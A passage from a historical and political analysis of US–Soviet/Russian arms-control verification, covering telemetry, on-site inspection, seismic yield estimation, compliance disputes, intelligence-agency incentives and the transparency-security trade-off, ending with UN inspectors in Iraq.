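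Telemetry shows how the rules developed. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its engineers. American ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites recorded these signals from Soviet tests, and analysts used them to estimate how well a missile performed and how much it could carry. In October 1969, American officials were already discussing a ban on suppressing telemetry, but the 1972 agreements contain no specific rule on it. Soviet engineers encrypted some of their signals, which may have violated the agreements' general ban on concealment.

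SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, so the two governments still had to agree on which measurements verification needed. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, banned encryption and jamming on most test flights and required each country to give the other recordings of the signals, with the information needed to interpret them. Its 2010 successor, New START, kept the exchange but limited it to five launches a year.

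The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added on-site inspection on a large scale. It eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and their locations. Inspectors then checked the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles, and confirmed that bases had closed. They could return to listed sites at short notice, and a permanent team in each country watched the gate of one missile plant.

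START extended this system to long-range weapons. *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (Boren, 1992), a committee assessment presented to the Senate, covered inspections and telemetry as well as America's own technical means. The intelligence agencies now had to combine what they collected with what the other government declared.

### A missile force with and without the treaty

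To see the difference, suppose a force has 40 missiles in silos, satellites have found every silo, and this type of missile has released as many as ten warheads in a test.

Without treaty data, an analyst knows that there are 40 launchers but not how many warheads they carry. If each missile carries one to ten, the total is between 40 and 400. Other intelligence may narrow the range, but photographs of closed silos won't. SALT II's counting rule would count all 40 toward its ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles, but the treaty didn't limit the total number of warheads. START did limit the total, and it assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads for the count. If that number were ten for this type, the force would count as 400 warheads, and the analyst still wouldn't know how many it really carried.

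Under New START, each country declared its deployed warheads and let the other check a sample. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the covered warheads. Suppose the hosts declared 160 warheads, four on each missile. Finding four on a randomly chosen missile would not prove the total, but the random check would make a false declaration riskier.

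If the hosts have understated the load on 10 of the 40 missiles, inspecting one missile at random has a 25 percent chance of exposing them. Over four separate inspections, each choosing at random from all 40, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent. If the hosts understated the load on only one missile, the chance of discovery over four inspections would be about 10 percent, but they would also gain much less.

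Notifications also help analysts interpret satellite images. A photograph of an empty silo may not show whether the missile has gone for repair, moved to a hidden site or left service. Under the treaty, the other country must report the move, and inspectors may later find the missile's serial number at the repair plant. Analysts can also use inspectors' findings to correct estimates based on satellites alone. Estimates of spare warheads in storage remain uncertain because New START did not limit them.

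This information gave the CIA a stronger stake in treaties than its work under SALT had, because the agency could still count silos after a treaty collapsed but could not send anyone to look inside them.

### Was monitoring money the price of ratification?

In October 1969 the NRO estimated what SALT monitoring might cost in the worst case. Using five-year averages, it put extra HEXAGON satellites at $96 million and extra GAMBITs at $48 million. Extra small signals satellites would add $8 million to $28 million. The figures for larger signals satellites are still secret. The government did not buy this expanded fleet, and The Space Review concludes that verification at first gave the NRO more work without more money.

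SALT was more useful for defending the NRO's existing programs. Nixon reversed the cancellation of HEXAGON in 1969, but the Budget Bureau tried to cancel it again that November. The intelligence agencies generally agreed that the start of the talks made HEXAGON more necessary than ever, and the program survived.

New money seems to have come near the end of the 1970s. Hans Mark, who directed the NRO then, later recalled that its budget was essentially flat in the first half of the decade and rose substantially only when he sought approval for large new programs, which he justified as essential for verifying SALT. This is the clearest case of an arms agreement helping the agency get new satellites, though the evidence is Mark's own recollection. Even here, the treaty may have been more an argument for the satellites than a condition of getting them, because satellites that could verify SALT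 II were just as useful without it.

The Senate could have made such spending a formal condition. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* explained that the Senate's consent in effect depends on its conditions being met, and that some conditions can bind the president without Moscow's agreement. However, the Senate Intelligence Committee, which was best placed to ask for monitoring money, did not control the treaty itself. Its report *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) described the committee's role as advising the Foreign Relations Committee and the full Senate on monitoring and counterintelligence, and its influence came from that advice.

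Congress had concerns about monitoring when the INF Treaty arrived. In November 1987, the House Intelligence Committee finished a three-year study that found gaps in American surveillance, including of the large stocks of undeployed missiles that the treaty would cover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*. The following February, the CIA's deputy director testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee about "INF monitoring resources", as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) calls them. The CIA has withheld nearly all of the text, so the released version doesn't show whether the senators were bargaining over satellites or just reviewing a budget.

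The committee's leaders did bargain openly over access. In May 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble* reported that David Boren, the chairman, and William Cohen, the senior Republican, had left a closed meeting dissatisfied with the administration's assurances about a dispute over on-site inspection. They said they would recommend delaying the Senate's vote until the two governments settled it. This is good evidence that they set a condition on the INF Treaty, but the condition concerned inspection rights, not money.

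Congress seems to have dealt with money for START monitoring well before the ratification vote. In its 1992 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee said it had followed the negotiations for nine years and had routinely addressed START monitoring in its annual intelligence authorization acts. Yearly decisions were probably more useful to the agencies than a single bargain at ratification, because satellites take many years to build. They also make it hard to tell how much of the budget depended on the treaty.

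The Senate's 2010 resolution approving New START required the president to certify, before the treaty took effect and every year afterward, that American technical means and the treaty's own procedures were together sufficient to monitor Russia's compliance. This requirement gave the intelligence agencies an argument for protecting their monitoring capability, but it didn't guarantee them a specific amount of funding.

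### The Pentagon's inspectors

On-site inspection created jobs that depended on treaties far more directly than the CIA's SALT work had. The Defense Department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, while the Senate was still considering the INF Treaty. Its first director was Army Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, and his deputies came from the arms control agency, the State Department and the FBI.

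The new agency sent American inspectors to Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones. Escorts had to give the visitors the access the treaty promised while keeping them away from everything else. This let the military protect its secrets during inspections, which probably made it more willing to accept intrusive verification.

The agency began with a single treaty but later took on START, limits on conventional forces in Europe, nuclear test agreements and the chemical weapons ban. Its future therefore depended on governments continuing to make treaties that needed inspectors, not on any one treaty. The CIA's four permanent SALT officers were a much smaller constituency.

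In 1998 the Pentagon merged the agency into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which also studied the effects of nuclear weapons and prepared defenses against chemical and biological ones. The merger gave the inspectors a permanent organization and preserved their skills. But it probably weakened the institution's stake in inspection treaties, because its leaders would still have plenty to do if they lost one.

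### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. By then the agencies had lost most of the data the treaty was supposed to provide. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) notes that Moscow suspended its participation in inspections after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia formally suspended the whole treaty in 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and telemetry.

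The expiry therefore ended the legal right to restore those exchanges, along with the treaty's ban on interference and concealment. Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, written before the treaty's 2021 extension, described New START as one of the few agreements still upholding non-interference. It also noted that the promise bound only the United States and Russia, so China had never accepted it.

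Some legal protection remains because two treaties on underground nuclear explosions, in force since 1990, contain similar promises and did not expire with New START. These promises cover only the monitoring of those two treaties, but Harris noted that systems for watching nuclear explosions also served SALT verification. An attack on a shared satellite could therefore still break a promise. A 1988 agreement to announce long-range missile launches also did not depend on New START.

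The informal arrangements offered the agencies much less. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. President Putin had separately offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year if the United States did the same. As described, neither arrangement would have restored inspections or data exchanges, so the agencies would have had to check any restraint with their own satellites.

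Even this restraint looked fragile by the summer. Mamrov (2026) reported for Russian state media in *Гатилов* that Moscow's envoy in Geneva accused Washington of being ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and return some aircraft to nuclear duty. On 5 August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer and wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two governments were not discussing the subject.

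Earlier debates are a better test of whether the data produced support, because the exchanges were then either working or about to start. In 2010 General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told senators that without New START the United States would quickly lose insight into Russian forces, and that its own planning would become more complicated and expensive. In January 2021, when the treaty was about to expire, the Pentagon's spokesman argued that the country must not lose the treaty's inspections and notifications. Both times, the Defense Department defended limits on its own weapons partly because the treaty gave it information about Russia's.

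Neither statement can be attributed only to an agency protecting its stake. In 2010 Chilton's command also expected large sums for modernizing nuclear weapons, and the spokesman was defending a new president's decision. In 2026 President Trump called New START badly negotiated and said it was "being grossly violated". His remarks do not show whether intelligence or defense officials had privately urged him to keep it. If they had, they could not have cited ongoing inspections, because Russia had ended those years before Trump let the treaty lapse.

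## When the agency that monitors a treaty is drawn into the dispute over compliance

In his 1971 lecture, Helms said that nobody had yet challenged the CIA's objectivity on SALT, but he was still uneasy. His officers had spent two years in interagency groups where departments fought over policy. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's job was to get treaties, and the Pentagon's was to keep the country militarily secure. Helms thought this contest was healthy as long as the CIA stayed out of it. He feared that an officer absorbed in the intelligence side of a dispute would "forget himself and step over the line" and begin arguing for a policy.

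Helms treated this as a matter of professional discipline, but the agency's own interests could produce the same result. An agency that monitors a treaty may be lenient about violations to preserve the treaty. If most of its work is still warning about a threat, it may instead find violations too readily.

### The SA-5 missile

Helms's own example was the SA-5, a Soviet missile built to shoot down aircraft. Some Americans believed that it could also hit ballistic missiles, or that Soviet engineers could upgrade it to do so. If they were right, any limits that negotiators drafted on missile defenses would be worth little without controls on the SA-5 as well. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reported that the SA-5 was deployed around roughly 110 Soviet urban areas, while the 1972 treaty allowed two missile-defense sites.

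A technical estimate could therefore determine the American negotiating position. Helms noticed that the departments divided over the SA-5 according to their hopes and fears. He wanted CIA officers to remain "steadfastly indifferent" to the consequences, even though they knew which department each answer would help. They were to explain their reasoning to everyone and leave the decision to others.

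The ABM Treaty left the SA-5 in place. It prohibited both countries from giving air-defense missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter long-range missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The dispute then shifted from the SA-5's capabilities to how Soviet crews were using it. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight.

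### How a suspicion reached the Soviet government

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a declassified hearing printed with a State Department report, describes how the US government handled a suspected violation. Intelligence analysts compared their observations with the text of the agreements. By 1979 an intelligence steering group oversaw this work, and a separate working group from several departments reviewed the evidence and prepared options. The working group was part of the committee that had replaced the Verification Panel. Difficult cases went to the heads of the departments, and the president decided whether to confront the Soviet Union.

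When the United States decided to raise a suspected violation, its commissioner did so in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the American and Soviet governments had set up in December 1972. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. The Commission spent most of its time on practical matters, such as how to dismantle a missile launcher, and only a small part on suspected violations. Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, thought this privacy made the exchanges more candid. He said Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in the room, including the word "cheating", but resented hearing it in public.

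Intelligence officers found the evidence, and a senior intelligence officer on the delegation then advised how much of it the Americans could reveal without exposing their sources. Some people also worked in both intelligence and arms control. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, had spent 14 years at the CIA before joining the arms control agency, and he later returned to run the CIA's Office of Strategic Research. He told the senators that he knew of no case in which protecting sources had stopped the United States from raising a complaint.

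The United States raised the SA-5 radar at a special session of the Commission in early 1975. The Soviet side denied having tested any air-defense radar in an ABM mode and added that the treaty did not restrict radars used for range safety or for measuring test flights. The Americans had made the latter point themselves in an April 1972 statement, and Graybeal thought that statement may have hurt their case. The radar activity stopped soon afterward. The State Department concluded that the activity had been ambiguous, and that the Soviet Union would have needed much more testing, of a visibly different kind, to turn the SA-5 into a missile defense.

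The Heritage Foundation was less reassured. It wrote that Soviet crews had run more than a dozen of these tests before the formal American complaint, enough to collect the data they wanted. On this reading, the Soviets stopped because the tests had succeeded, while the State Department's account suggests they stopped because of the complaint. The United States could tell from its sensors that the radar had stopped, but could not tell which explanation was right.

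### Two more cases and their critics

The dispute over the SS-19 missile was about the meaning of the 1972 Interim Agreement. The agreement prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two governments could not agree on a definition of "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the biggest existing light missile. This was the SS-11, which had a volume of about 70 cubic meters. The Soviet Union then replaced some SS-11s with SS-19s, which the Heritage Foundation put at about 100 cubic meters.

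Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the missile violated only the American statement, which did not bind Moscow. The Heritage Foundation agreed that the missile had violated the spirit of the agreement "but not its letter". However, it drew the harsher conclusion that Moscow would exploit whatever an agreement left undefined. Better intelligence could not have settled the American debate, because both sides accepted the same facts and largely agreed on the law.

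The timing was also in dispute. Soviet tests of the SS-19 began in April 1973, but the United States did not raise the missile in the Commission until early 1975. Raymond McCrory, who headed the CIA's SALT Support Staff, explained that analysts had needed time to measure the missile's volume with any precision. Graybeal added that officials had also been debating how to approach the problem. One reason concerned monitoring and the other policy, but a suspicious outsider would have seen both as reluctance to complain.

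In another case the Soviet Union clearly missed a deadline. It could deploy more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it scrapped older launchers in exchange. Under the Commission's procedures, it had to finish dismantling them within four months after a new submarine began sea trials. It had to dismantle 51 launchers by early 1976, and it admitted, before the Americans could complain, that it had not finished dismantling 41 of them on time. Graybeal called this a clear violation of the procedures and the only violation he knew of.

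McCrory testified that the CIA had no evidence the Soviet Union had ever had more usable launchers than the agreement allowed. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether missing the deadline was at least a technical breach of the agreement. McCrory showed the discipline Helms had wanted, answering that he was not a lawyer and would leave that to others. This only partly answered Muskie's question, and Graybeal had to explain that the procedures were legally binding. The Heritage Foundation saw even small lapses as a sign that Moscow would exploit any apparent relaxation in American surveillance.

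The Soviet Union also complained that the shelters American crews had put over Minuteman missile silos while modernizing them, which covered about 2,700 square feet, looked like deliberate concealment. The United States answered that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by nearly half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. Graybeal considered this the one legitimate Soviet complaint. Buchheim said the Soviet side insisted on raising about as many issues as the Americans did, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of either country's behavior.

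### The Threshold Test Ban and the size of Soviet explosions

In July 1974 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the yield, or total energy, of underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the director of the arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon first proposed 100 in Moscow, but he then heard from Washington that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, so van der Vink and Paine think 150 was most likely chosen because it interfered least with American weapons work.

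Stations around the world easily detect an explosion that large, but its yield is harder to measure. The first waves to arrive are P waves, which travel through the earth by compression, much like sound. Seismologists measure the largest swing in the first few seconds, correct for the wave's period and the distance it has traveled, and average the results from many stations to get a magnitude. They then convert magnitude into yield:

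M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base ten. A and B are constants that seismologists derive from explosions of known yield. For the original American formula, those explosions were US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

Analysts need the bias correction because the ground differs from one test site to another. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet sites in Kazakhstan and on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya weakens them less, so a bomb exploded there produces a larger magnitude than the same bomb in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula without a correction would overestimate the yield of every Soviet test. The United States had seen this error with its own Longshot test, in which an 80-kiloton device was exploded on an Alaskan island in 1965.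 The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The United States classified the values of A and B that it used, so this example assumes that B is 0.75. A cancels out when we compare the corrected and uncorrected yields for the same signal, and the uncorrected yield is too high by a factor of 10^(bias ÷ B). The table starts with a Soviet test that would measure 300 kilotons on the Nevada formula.

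| Bias correction, in magnitude units | Estimated yield | Result under the 150-kiloton limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 kilotons | Twice the limit |
| 0.1 | 221 kilotons | Well over |
| 0.2 | 162 kilotons | Slightly over |
| 0.3 | 119 kilotons | Within the limit |

The same signal therefore indicates a violation if the correction is 0.2 and compliance if it is 0.3. On the same assumption, Longshot would have needed a correction of about 0.43, although the rock under an Alaskan island may differ from the rock under Kazakhstan.

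Even the right correction leaves some random error. If the uncertainty is a factor of 1.28, a 150-kiloton test will give an estimate between about 117 and 192 kilotons roughly two times in three, and above 192 about one time in six. The Soviet Union conducted about 278 underground explosions in the 14 years before the treaty was ratified, so if it tested near the limit fairly often, some estimates would exceed 150 kilotons by chance. The treaty arrangements also excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

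### Who defended which calibration

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of using the correction to excuse Soviet cheating. It said that officials lowered their estimates in 1977 to account for the rock, so tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now counted as compliant. The foundation suspected a political motive because the administration would otherwise have had to challenge Moscow directly.

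The administration had a political reason to welcome lower estimates, since Carter was seeking a complete ban on tests. But Longshot shows that the physics behind them was known before he took office. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that neglecting differences between the test sites had inflated estimates of Soviet yields and produced false charges of cheating. Evernden worked for the US Geological Survey, a civilian science agency. Using the best estimate of the correction, van der Vink and Paine found that a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but all fell within the scatter expected if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less.

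The Reagan administration nevertheless described Soviet violations as "likely". These accounts mainly describe a dispute between two administrations, and between officials and outside scientists. The accounts do not establish that the CIA defended one calibration and the Pentagon the other, so they are better evidence of how governments used the uncertainty than of how an intelligence agency did.

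Congress asked for a separate review from its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) drew on the weapons laboratories, the Air Force center that monitored foreign tests, university seismologists and McCrory, who had by then left the CIA. It found the pattern of Soviet yields consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink directed the study, so his later article with Paine is not independent support for it. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

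### What settled the matter

To reduce the uncertainty, the treaty required each country, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area so that seismologists could calibrate their formulas. But the United States did not ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions well enough. The two countries did not exchange the data, which would have eased those doubts, until June 1988, about 12 years after the limit took effect.

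The Reagan administration wanted measurements at the test site itself. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the yield. *Test ban compliance*, in *Science* magazine, presented the argument that such methods were needed because distant seismic stations could not estimate yields accurately enough.

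The two governments tried both methods on a Soviet test on 14 September 1988. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from distant seismic records, using formulas worked out beforehand. The result was very close to the on-site measurements and supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied. The test directly checked the disputed calibration, though it could not establish the size of every earlier test.

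The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, after the two governments had agreed on detailed verification procedures. Supporters of seismic monitoring could also point to a successful experiment. But van der Vink and Paine argue that accuracy had never been the main obstacle, and that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to avoid debating whether the United States should stop developing weapons that needed testing. Van der Vink and Paine favored further limits, so their account of their opponents' motives deserves some caution, but it does explain why better seismology alone failed to end the argument.

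### Evidence of bias in either direction

The inflated yield estimates are the best evidence here that a government overstated violations. They fit the fear that threat-focused organizations exaggerate but do not prove it, because a neutral analyst who used the Nevada formula without correcting it would also have overestimated the yields. The Reagan administration's reasons for opposing a test ban also went well beyond any intelligence agency's wish to protect its work.

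Critics of SALT had more reason to suspect understatement. They could point to the delay over the SS-19, the dozen or more radar tests and the administration's wish to get SALT II ratified. They also doubted the government's explanation that fires along broken Soviet gas pipelines had caused the bright infrared signals that seemed to blind American satellites in 1975. The Heritage Foundation reported that military analysts were unconvinced, because the energy was 10 to 1,000 times what a missile launch or a natural fire would produce.

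These cases raise fair questions about the government's willingness to complain, but the president, not the CIA, decided which complaints to make. One piece of evidence about the CIA's own estimates comes from 1975, when it expected Moscow to report six submarine launchers above the 740 level and Moscow reported 23. The CIA had underestimated the Soviet force, as an agency protecting the treaty might, but it then confirmed the higher number and told the senators about its mistake. One error doesn't establish a pattern, and an agency intent on hiding violations would have had little reason to confirm Moscow's figure.

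Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that an unanswered suspicion would fester and destroy confidence in the agreement. If so, an agency with a stake in a treaty has a reason to report violations promptly. This argument is plausible when the suspicion is probably mistaken or the violation is easy to fix, but less convincing when reporting the violation might itself end the treaty.

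### What counts as adequate

A country's officials can know a great deal about a possible violation and still disagree about whether they know enough. Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who studies arms control, argues that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. People with different views of a treaty have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept, which no instrument can determine.

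The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar position from the technical side. It wrote that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires judging its benefits, the likelihood of cheating and the harm cheating would do. Under a complete test ban, some explosions would always be too small to detect reliably, but the ban could still serve the national interest if its benefits outweighed what a cheater might gain from those explosions.

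Graybeal told senators to ask anyone who used the phrase "adequate verification" what standard he had in mind. Someone who believed a small nuclear force would deter an attack might not worry about minor violations, while someone who feared for the survival of American missiles would want every provision checked. He also suggested asking whether the United States would have to watch the same Soviet weapons even without a treaty.

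The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows how such a settlement can fail. According to van der Vink and Paine, President Carter set the treaty aside because he feared the Senate would attach conditions that blocked a complete ban. The next two administrations left it unratified because they feared ratification would lead to a complete ban. Meanwhile, the instruments for monitoring the treaty improved.

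If Gallagher is right, an intelligence agency cannot end a compliance dispute by being more objective. It can tell the parties what the evidence supports and how much uncertainty remains, but it takes a side if it also declares that uncertainty acceptable.

### Attempts to keep the findings honest

The United States tried to protect the CIA by leaving the compliance judgment to policymakers. McCrory's answer to Muskie shows that officers took this rule seriously. The rule works best when the agency's finding doesn't settle whether a country has complied, as with an unfinished dismantling job. It protects the agency much less when a treaty sets a numerical limit. Once an analyst has chosen a bias correction and reported 119 or 162 kilotons, anyone can compare the result with the 150-kiloton limit, and policymakers have little left to decide except whether to complain.

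Rival analysis can expose a choice of this kind. Departments with different interests reviewed the same evidence in the interagency working group, but they all worked under the same president and much the same secrecy. Outsiders could check the evidence on the test ban because seismic waves cross borders. University scientists and foreigners could record Soviet explosions themselves. For example, Ringdal and Marshall studied the main Soviet site in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989), part of a technical series published in Norway. Outsiders could not check the CIA's measurement of the SS-19 this way because the evidence was secret.

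Congress was a further check, and its requests made much of the SALT record public. Six committees received any formal understandings that the Commission reached, and the Senate Intelligence Committee also saw the CIA's monitoring reports. But as Buchheim and McCrory told Senator John Glenn, the committees did not get the minutes of the interagency group that decided which suspicions to put before the president. This made it harder for them to review complaints that the United States had dropped than those it had made.

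Glenn objected to this gap. The administration was spending heavily to sell SALT II to the public, and he predicted that afterward nobody would want to report a major violation, so warnings would be weakened before they reached the president. Graybeal disagreed, but he had run the process and still defended it. Muskie saw a related problem in the secrecy. He said the public was more likely to believe a specific, unanswered accusation than a general assurance that the government had dealt with everything. The declassified transcript of the hearing still omitted some of the CIA's answers about late dismantling.

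## Why information that verifies a treaty can also help an attacker

The disputes over the SA-5 and Soviet nuclear tests centered on evidence that the United States had collected from outside Soviet territory. When outside sensors can't check a limit, the monitored country must admit inspectors or hand over data. Either may reveal more than the other side needs to know. For example, a list of missile bases that inspectors use to find the sites would also show a bomber crew where they are.

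The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They ask why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons when an agreement could save both of them money. The usual explanation, that each government fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because a government could remove that fear by letting its rival look anywhere. They therefore try to explain why governments refuse to allow this.

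### A minimum and a maximum of access

In the model, one state might build a new weapon while another tries to monitor it. Without a deal, the first state arms, and the second may respond by building its own weapons, imposing sanctions or attacking. Under a deal, the first state gives up the weapon in return for concessions from the second. Either state will break the deal if doing so leaves it better off.

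The monitored state will keep its promise only if the chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The monitoring state will keep its promise only if it hasn't learned so much from its access that it would rather attack, or win an arms race, than continue the deal. This second condition is the security requirement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of access and the second a maximum, so a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

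Sometimes satellites and spies alone can collect the minimum information needed to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman call a deal monitored this way "closed" because the monitored state opens nothing and takes on no new risk. An open deal requires that state's cooperation. Their model implies that if openness carried no military risk, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could keep opening up until cheating stopped being worthwhile. The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out generals and intelligence officers with interests of their own.

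This example uses invented numbers and simpler arithmetic than the paper, which follows the two states over many rounds. State B has promised not to build a weapon. It gains 60 points if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if State A catches it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 60(1 − p) − 40p, or 60 − 100p, so B will comply once p reaches 60 percent. For A, keeping the deal is worth 50 points. Attacking B is worth 30 if A has no inside information about B, and more if it does.

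| Access for A's inspectors | Chance of catching B | Value to A of attacking, if B's other secrets are elsewhere | Value to A of attacking, if they are at the same sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30 | 30 |
| Declared sites only | 65% | 40 | 55 |
| Anywhere, at any time | 95% | 65 | 80 |

When B keeps its other secrets elsewhere, visits to declared sites satisfy both states because they are likely enough to expose cheating and A still prefers the deal, worth 50, to an attack, worth 40. When the secrets are at the same sites, no level of inspection satisfies both. Visits to declared sites then raise the value of an attack to 55, more than the deal is worth, so B refuses them even if it has nothing illegal to hide. Fewer visits don't work either, because cutting them until an attack is worth only 50 lowers the chance of detection to 56 percent, assuming both figures change evenly between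 the first two rows.

### Silos, warships and missile factories

Fixed missile silos were an easy case because American satellites were already counting them before SALT. A ceiling on silos therefore exposed almost nothing new about Soviet forces. The CIA could count the silos without Soviet permission, so Moscow did not have to trust it. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 and similar limits succeeded in SALT because satellites improved in between.

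The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Limits on armies and air forces failed. Checking them would have required inspectors, because a conscript could return to civilian life and still be a trained soldier, and a factory for civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Britain refused inspectors partly because it feared that France, its ally, would find out how low British stocks of war material had fallen and stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

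The danger therefore depends on what else is near the weapon and how hard the weapon is to recognize. Inspectors can verify a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs by visiting a few large plants, but to verify a ban on turning the material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases for work that resembles ordinary explosives testing. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that civilian uses add a further difficulty, because governments want to restrain the weapon without giving up the civilian technology.

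Negotiators can sometimes reduce this trade-off. In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. It then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories, and decided it could not accept its own proposal. The CIA recommended dropping inspections. The eventual solution included a sensor at one missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

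Soviet political leaders also lowered their estimate of the danger, concluding that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A threat-focused organization usually knows best what an inspector might learn, but it may also have reasons to exaggerate the harm.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is hard to reconcile with that claim, because distant seismic stations could monitor it, yet the American dispute over a complete ban still delayed ratification for 16 years. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise argues that protection against espionage matters little until both governments are willing to bargain. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book,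 *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role, describing leadership changes and social unrest as conditions that can make agreements possible.

### Why better sensors don't settle the problem

Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that whether better sensors make agreements easier depends on where the sensors are. A better satellite lets governments limit smaller objects without admitting inspectors. If the satellite is commercial, a government can also publish its pictures as evidence of a violation without revealing what its own secret satellites can do.

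When a sensor is inside the monitored country, the host has to know what it records. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. A host can decide where an inspector goes and confiscate his notes, but it can't fully control where he looks or check what he remembers. It can, however, fix the direction and resolution of a mounted camera. The owner of a more advanced device may have to explain how it works to prove that it collects only what the treaty allows, and those details may be secret. An old instrument that both sides understand can therefore be more acceptable than a better new one.

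Drones do badly by this standard because they can change course and look at something else. With artificial intelligence, a host can no longer be sure which details to hide, because software might combine a harmless detail with thousands of others to reveal something sensitive. Vaynman's examples of easily fooled image software date from 2021 and are a poor guide to current systems, but the concern about combining details grows as the software improves.

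Technology that hides violations makes agreement harder, but technology can also make inspections safer by hiding unrelated secrets. For example, researchers have designed devices that confirm a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. But no device helps when an attacker wants the same fact that proves compliance, such as the location of a base.

### American eavesdropping through the UN inspectors in Iraq

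After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy the non-nuclear weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, handled the nuclear program. UNSCOM depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence.

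American intelligence agencies used this arrangement in two ways, and the evidence for the first is much firmer. A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes an operation approved in 1996 by UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus. Inspectors carried commercial radio scanners and recorded the coded messages of the units that hid Iraq's weapons. Those units also guarded President Saddam Hussein and used the same frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for hidden weapons also collected messages about his security. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings.

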